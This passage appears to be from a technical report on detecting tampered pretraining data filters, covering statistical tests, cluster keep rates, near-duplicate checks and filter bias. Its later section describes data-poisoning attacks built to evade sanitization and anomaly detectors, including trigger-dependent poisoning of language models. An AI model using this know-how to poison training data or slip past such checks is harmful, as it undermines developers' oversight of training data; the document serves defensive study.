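A sample of the corpus may be enough to detect the tampering. In a random 0.1% of the corpus, the cluster of software pages would contain about 20 documents. Of these, an untampered filter would reject an average of 0.5 that the reference keeps, while the altered filter would reject about 10. Even with half a million clusters, chance would almost never produce a count that high. Scoring the sample would take two to four GPU hours. But this works only if the cluster closely matches the targeted class. Small or scattered classes are the hardest to find, and even the full corpus may not provide enough documents to detect tampering with them.

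### What to do with disputed documents

The developer can't examine all 500 million disagreements, so they need a rule for what goes into the training set. Keeping every document that either filter accepts protects against tampering that makes the filter drop documents. In the running example, this rule would keep 10,500 software pages with an honest filter and 10,000 with the altered one, so the tampering would have almost no effect. The rule also enlarges the training set from 1 billion documents to 1.25 billion.

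Su and colleagues used a version of this rule to get more text, not for security. They scored every document with the DCLM classifier and their two rebuilt classifiers, then gave it the highest of the three scores. This raised the share of text rated high quality to 25%, from 9 to 14% with each classifier alone. A language model trained on the combined selection averaged 59.4 on benchmarks, compared with 58.0 to 58.4 for models trained on each classifier's selection. So a developer can probably accept the extra documents without a loss in average quality.

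The same rule makes it easier to tamper with a filter so that it admits planted documents, because a document gets in if either filter accepts it. Keeping only documents that both filters accept would block planted text unless the reference also accepted it, but the altered filter in the example could then remove every software page, even those the reference accepted. It would also shrink the training set, drastically if the filters are independent, since the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers agreed on only about a tenth of the documents that at least one of them chose.

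A developer who worries about both directions can send disputed documents to a third filter and go with the majority decision. An attacker would then have to alter two of the three filters. Where disagreements are unusually concentrated, a majority decision isn't enough, because the concentration may be the only sign of tampering. The developer should read a few dozen disputed pages from each of the most extreme clusters and check whether the suspect filter's decisions fit its stated purpose. If they don't, the developer can test the filter on new pages about the same subject.

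## Looking for anomalies in the distribution of scores

Developers usually store every document's score, so they can look for tampering in the scores without writing probes or running a second filter. They compare the scores with one another and with known facts about each document, such as its topic, website, language and date. These checks take almost no compute. Their main weakness is that the suspect filter produced the scores, so whoever altered it could also influence them.

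### Comparing the whole distribution

The simplest check compares the scores with the distribution an unaltered filter should give, which the developer might take from an earlier run. The usual tool is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible score, the developer compares the share of documents that should fall at or below it with the share that does. The test statistic is the largest gap between these shares. If nobody has tampered with the filter, the gap exceeds 1.36/√*n* only 5% of the time, where *n* is the number of scores. For the 10 billion documents in the running example, that limit is 0.0000136.

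The altered filter moves 10,000 software pages from above the threshold to below it, which changes the share below the threshold by one in a million. Chance alone can produce a gap almost 14 times as large. To shrink the gap that chance can produce to one in a million, the developer would need about 1.85 trillion scores, 185 times as many as the corpus holds. That assumes the developer knows the honest distribution exactly. If the developer estimates it from another sample of the same size, each sample needs about 3.7 trillion scores.

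Other kinds of tampering would also take a very large number of scores to detect. If the altered filter gave all 20,000 software pages the lowest possible score, the gap could reach two in a million, and the test would need about 460 billion scores. If the filter admitted 250 planted documents, the gap would be one in 40 million, and the test would need about 3,000 trillion.

The developer could just count the documents kept, but that count would vary by about 30,000 between random corpora of this size, three times the loss caused by the tampering. Real corpora vary more than random ones because each new web snapshot contains different sites.

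### Tests built for rare deviations

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test misses a few thousand odd scores because it treats a gap between the observed and expected distributions the same way at the edges as in the crowded middle. Odd scores are easier to detect at the edges, where there are few untampered scores. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops an idea of the statistician John Tukey into a test, called *higher criticism*, that takes advantage of this.

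The developer first turns each score into a *p-value*, the probability that an honest filter would give a score at least that unusual. With an honest filter, 1% of the p-values fall below 0.01, 0.1% below 0.001, and so on. For any level α, the developer can then measure how far the observed share is from the expected one:

*z*(α) = (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α)/*n*)

Higher criticism counts the p-values below each of many levels, calculates how many standard deviations (*z*) each count is above the expected number, and takes the largest *z*. Without tampering, 10 billion scores would produce about 10 p-values below one in a billion, give or take 3. If tampering added 60 more, *z* would be about 19 at that level, although 60 documents would have no visible effect on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.

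There is a limit to what such a test can find. In the standard model, most of the *n* scores follow a bell curve, and a fraction *n*^(−β) follow the same curve shifted by √(2*r* ln *n*) standard deviations. A larger β means fewer altered scores, and a larger *r* means a bigger shift. As *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) sets out, the altered scores are detectable if

- β < 1/2 + *r*, when *r* is at most 1/4
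- β < 1 − (1 − √*r*)², when *r* is between 1/4 and 1

This is the *detection boundary*. When *r* is below it, every test becomes no better than guessing as *n* grows. Donoho and Jin showed that higher criticism succeeds whenever *r* is above it, even if the developer doesn't know β or *r*.

For 10 billion scores, the boundary works out as follows:

| Altered scores | Share of the corpus | Smallest detectable shift, in standard deviations |
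| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 3.0 |
| 250 | 0.0000025% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.00000001% | 6.8 |

These figures are optimistic, because the boundary describes what happens as *n* grows without limit. With 10,000 altered scores and a shift of 2.1, the largest *z* that tampering would add on average is about 0.6, even with 10 billion scores. At a shift of 3, it is about 4.5, which is probably enough to notice. So higher criticism could find 10,000 altered documents in this corpus, but only if their scores are clearly unusual. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need a corpus hundreds of times larger to find them.

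The unaltered filter drops 90% of all documents, so a low score for a page about obscure software is common. An altered filter that admits planted text can likewise give that text the score of an ordinary good page, which one document in ten already receives. Higher criticism on the raw scores would detect neither change.

Looking for anomalies could work if the developer tests how far each score is from a prediction. Suppose the developer predicts a page's score from its subject, length and type of website, with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the unaltered filter would score a software manual at 3, as predicted, and the altered one scores it at 1, the page is 2.9 standard deviations too low. That is close to the deviation the test needs for 10,000 pages. But the prediction must not be too detailed. If the predictor is fitted to the suspect filter's scores and its inputs include the program's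 name, it would learn to predict low scores for that program's pages, and they would no longer stand out.

The test also needs accurate p-values far out in the tail, where the developer has the least data. A sample of 46,867 held-out pages is too small to show how often an untampered filter makes an error so large that it should occur only once in a million pages. The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is less of a problem in theory. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived the detection boundary for a much wider range of distributions and showed that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. According to *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), the spread of the altered scores matters as well as their average. The standard theory also assumes that scores are independent, but pages from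 the same website tend to have similar scores.

### Checks on groups of documents

The developer can avoid some of these problems by testing groups of documents, such as those from the same topic, website, language or month, and computing one p-value from each group's keep rate. Donoho and Kipnis adapted higher criticism to compare two large tables of counts when nobody knows in advance which entries differ. One of their examples is public-health surveillance, where an outbreak may raise the counts in a few of many categories. A developer could use the same method to compare how many documents the filter kept from each group in two runs.

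Comparing the two tables reveals an alteration made between the runs. If someone altered the filter before the first run, both tables contain the effect, and the developer has to compare each group's rate with the rates of similar groups.

If a group consists of exactly the 20,000 software pages, its keep rate falls from 50% to zero, which any test would detect. If the pages instead make up 1% of each of 100 clusters, each of those clusters loses about 100 of the 2,080 documents it would have kept, or 2.3 standard deviations. With half a million clusters, the theoretical boundary for detecting 100 affected ones is about 2.0 standard deviations. In practice, though, the tampering would raise *z* by little more than 1, so it would probably go unnoticed.

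The developer can also look at scores near the threshold. The number of documents usually changes smoothly from one score to the next. If someone altered the filter to move certain pages just below the threshold, there would be too many documents below it and too few above. However, moving 10,000 pages would not be noticeable in the whole corpus. If 2% of all documents score between 2.4 and 2.5, that band holds 200 million documents, and adding 10,000 would change the count by less than its random variation of about 14,000.

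Within a cluster, the number of documents in a narrow band of scores can be a better signal of tampering than the keep rate. In the cluster with 1% software pages, the band would normally hold about 400 documents. If the altered filter moved the cluster's 100 software pages into that band, the excess would be 5 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for the keep rate. An attacker can avoid creating this excess by spreading the new scores over the ordinary low range. The developer also has to store the decimal scores, because rounding to whole numbers erases the pattern.

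A third check is to look for nearly identical pages with very different scores. The web contains many copies of the same text, and a developer can compare their scores before the pipeline removes duplicates. If two copies differ in only a few words and one scores 3.5 and the other 0.5, those words may be a mark. Unlike a probe test with matched pairs, this check doesn't require anyone to guess the mark first. It can't detect tampering that targets a natural class, such as software pages, because the altered filter treats every copy of such a page the same way.

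Untampered filters also score some copies of the same text differently. For example, a long menu at the top of one copy can push much of the shared text past the 512-token window of FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

| Tampering | Distribution of all scores | Keep rates by group | Scores near the threshold | Near-identical pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drops a natural class, with ordinary low scores | No sign | Visible if a group closely matches the class | No sign | No sign |
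| Drops a natural class, with scores just below the threshold | No sign | Visible if a group closely matches the class | Visible within a group that contains enough of the class | No sign |
| Drops pages that carry a mark | No sign | Visible if most marked pages share a group | Visible only if the new scores bunch together | Visible if unmarked copies exist |
| Admits planted documents | No sign | Visible if they share a website or appeared in a short period | Visible only if their scores bunch together | Visible if they copy existing pages |
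| Changes the code around the filter, not the scores | No sign | Visible if a group closely matches the class | Decisions that contradict the scores | Copies with equal scores and different decisions |

Planted documents can be easy to find if the attacker is careless. If 250 of them come from one new website and the filter keeps them all, the site's keep rate is 100%, compared with about 10% for an average site. If they come from 250 established sites, none of those sites will look unusual.

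### How uneven an honest filter is

Filters that haven't been tampered with also score some groups higher than others, as the gap between law and fashion pages showed. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas with an NVIDIA classifier and scored 20,000 pages from each with the unaltered FineWeb-Edu filter. Science pages scored among the highest, as expected from an educational filter. At a threshold of 3 or 4, some subjects were clearly over-represented in the kept text.

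Rewording the pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the average score in all 26 areas. For books and literature, the lower quarter of the reworded pages scored almost as high as the middle of the originals. The rewording affected two NVIDIA classifiers more than FineWeb-Edu's, raising their average scores from about 1.2 to 1.6.

A website written like an encyclopedia may have a high keep rate even with an untampered filter. A page scoring higher than a reader thinks it should isn't strong evidence of tampering either. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students rate each of 100 pages using the same criteria as the language model whose ratings train such filters. The students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot when the pages were reworded, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

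Lucy and colleagues measured how much a website's topic and region affected several filters. For a quality filter modelled on Wikipedia, books and web text, topic mattered much more than region. The largest coefficients shown for topics were 0.41 in favour of news and media sites and −0.57 against cleaning and repair services, while no region's coefficient was above 0.09. Different filters favour different topics. Another filter favoured software sites, which would make a drop in software pages stand out more in the running example.

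Filters meant to remove harmful text have their own biases. *What Are They Filtering Out?*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, measures how seven filtering methods affect mentions of people. The researchers took five samples of about 100,000 pages each from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They linked the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people, then counted how many mentions each method removed. They sorted people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial:

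| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list (Shutterstock) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Word list (Hatebase) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier (hate speech) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
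| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on popular web links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed more mentions of women, while the quality filters removed more mentions of men. Part of the difference comes from what the pages were about. Among Western women, the harm filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, although that was not among the most common occupations in the data. The study covers only people listed in the database, which contains more men than women and more Westerners than others, so it may not reflect how the filters treat everyone else.

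The gap for profanity-check shows how misleading a significance test can be. Each sample had about 22,000 mentions of Western women, and the filter removed about 197 of them. At the rate for Western men, it would have removed about 47. By a simple calculation, the excess is 22 standard deviations, even though nobody had tampered with the filter. That calculation overstates the certainty because mentions on the same page aren't independent. The harm filters also differ a lot from each other. profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged, so one filter may remove many mentions of a group that another mostly keeps.

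An odd group is therefore a lead, not proof of tampering. The developer can narrow the search by comparing each group with others of similar topic, format and language, but some variation will remain. If keep rates still vary between comparable groups with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a group would have to fall 26 points below its expected rate to reach the 5.2 standard deviations that stand out among half a million groups. If the untampered filter keeps half of the software pages, those pages would have to make up about half of the group to cause that drop. With a rebuilt reference filter, about 11% was enough, because the two filters share most of the biases behind this variation and comparing them cancels those biases.

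### When someone designs the tampering to look normal

All of these checks find documents that look unusual, so an attacker who knows about them can try to make the documents look ordinary. The best evidence on how well this works comes from attacks on training data, not on filters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studies a developer who runs one of five anomaly detectors before training a classifier and discards the 5% of examples in each category that look most unusual. The detectors measure, for instance, an example's distance from the centre of its category or from its nearest neighbours.

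Adding 3% poisoned examples raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, even with the detector that worked best in each case. Earlier attacks, which did not take the detectors into account, failed against them. The detectors check each example on its own or relative to its neighbours, and a coordinated set of poisoned examples can look normal either way.

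Koh and colleagues tested the attack only on linear classifiers, and it was much weaker on two image datasets. They also let the attacker see the test data. Without that access, the best attack on the spam emails reached 19% error. When the attacker guessed the developer's training method wrongly, a detector that discards the examples a trained model fits worst recovered much of the lost accuracy. The attack also aimed to raise the overall error rate. An attack that only needs to change how a filter treats one small class should require less poisoned data and be easier to disguise.

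Koh and colleagues note that effective defences in earlier work usually rely on extra information, such as a trusted dataset or the date each example arrived. Dates help because an attacker's examples may all arrive within a short period. For the same reason, it is worth calculating a filter's keep rates by month.

Newer studies of language models support the same conclusion, though they concern fine-tuning examples. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the poisoned answers had a lower average perplexity than the clean ones (7.8 compared with 14.1), so a filter that discards improbable text would be more likely to keep them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on data in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. The researchers set each detector to flag 2% of the examples, and most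 versions flagged none of the poisoned ones.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested 11 defences that filter or rewrite training data, including one that used a language model given an explanation of how the attack worked. The poisoned data still changed the models trained on it. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the change, but did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger. The attack's effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples, so it would probably be much weaker at the tiny shares that a narrowly altered filter lets through.

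*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for models that summarise text. Poisoning 10% of the training data in a way meant to evade the check on individual examples reduced the share that check caught from 90.4% to 73.8%. A separate check on the trained models still flagged every poisoned one, although their average score of 8.1 was not far above the cut-off of 7.5. This second check worked because the poisoning changed the models' general behaviour, which a narrowly altered filter would not do.
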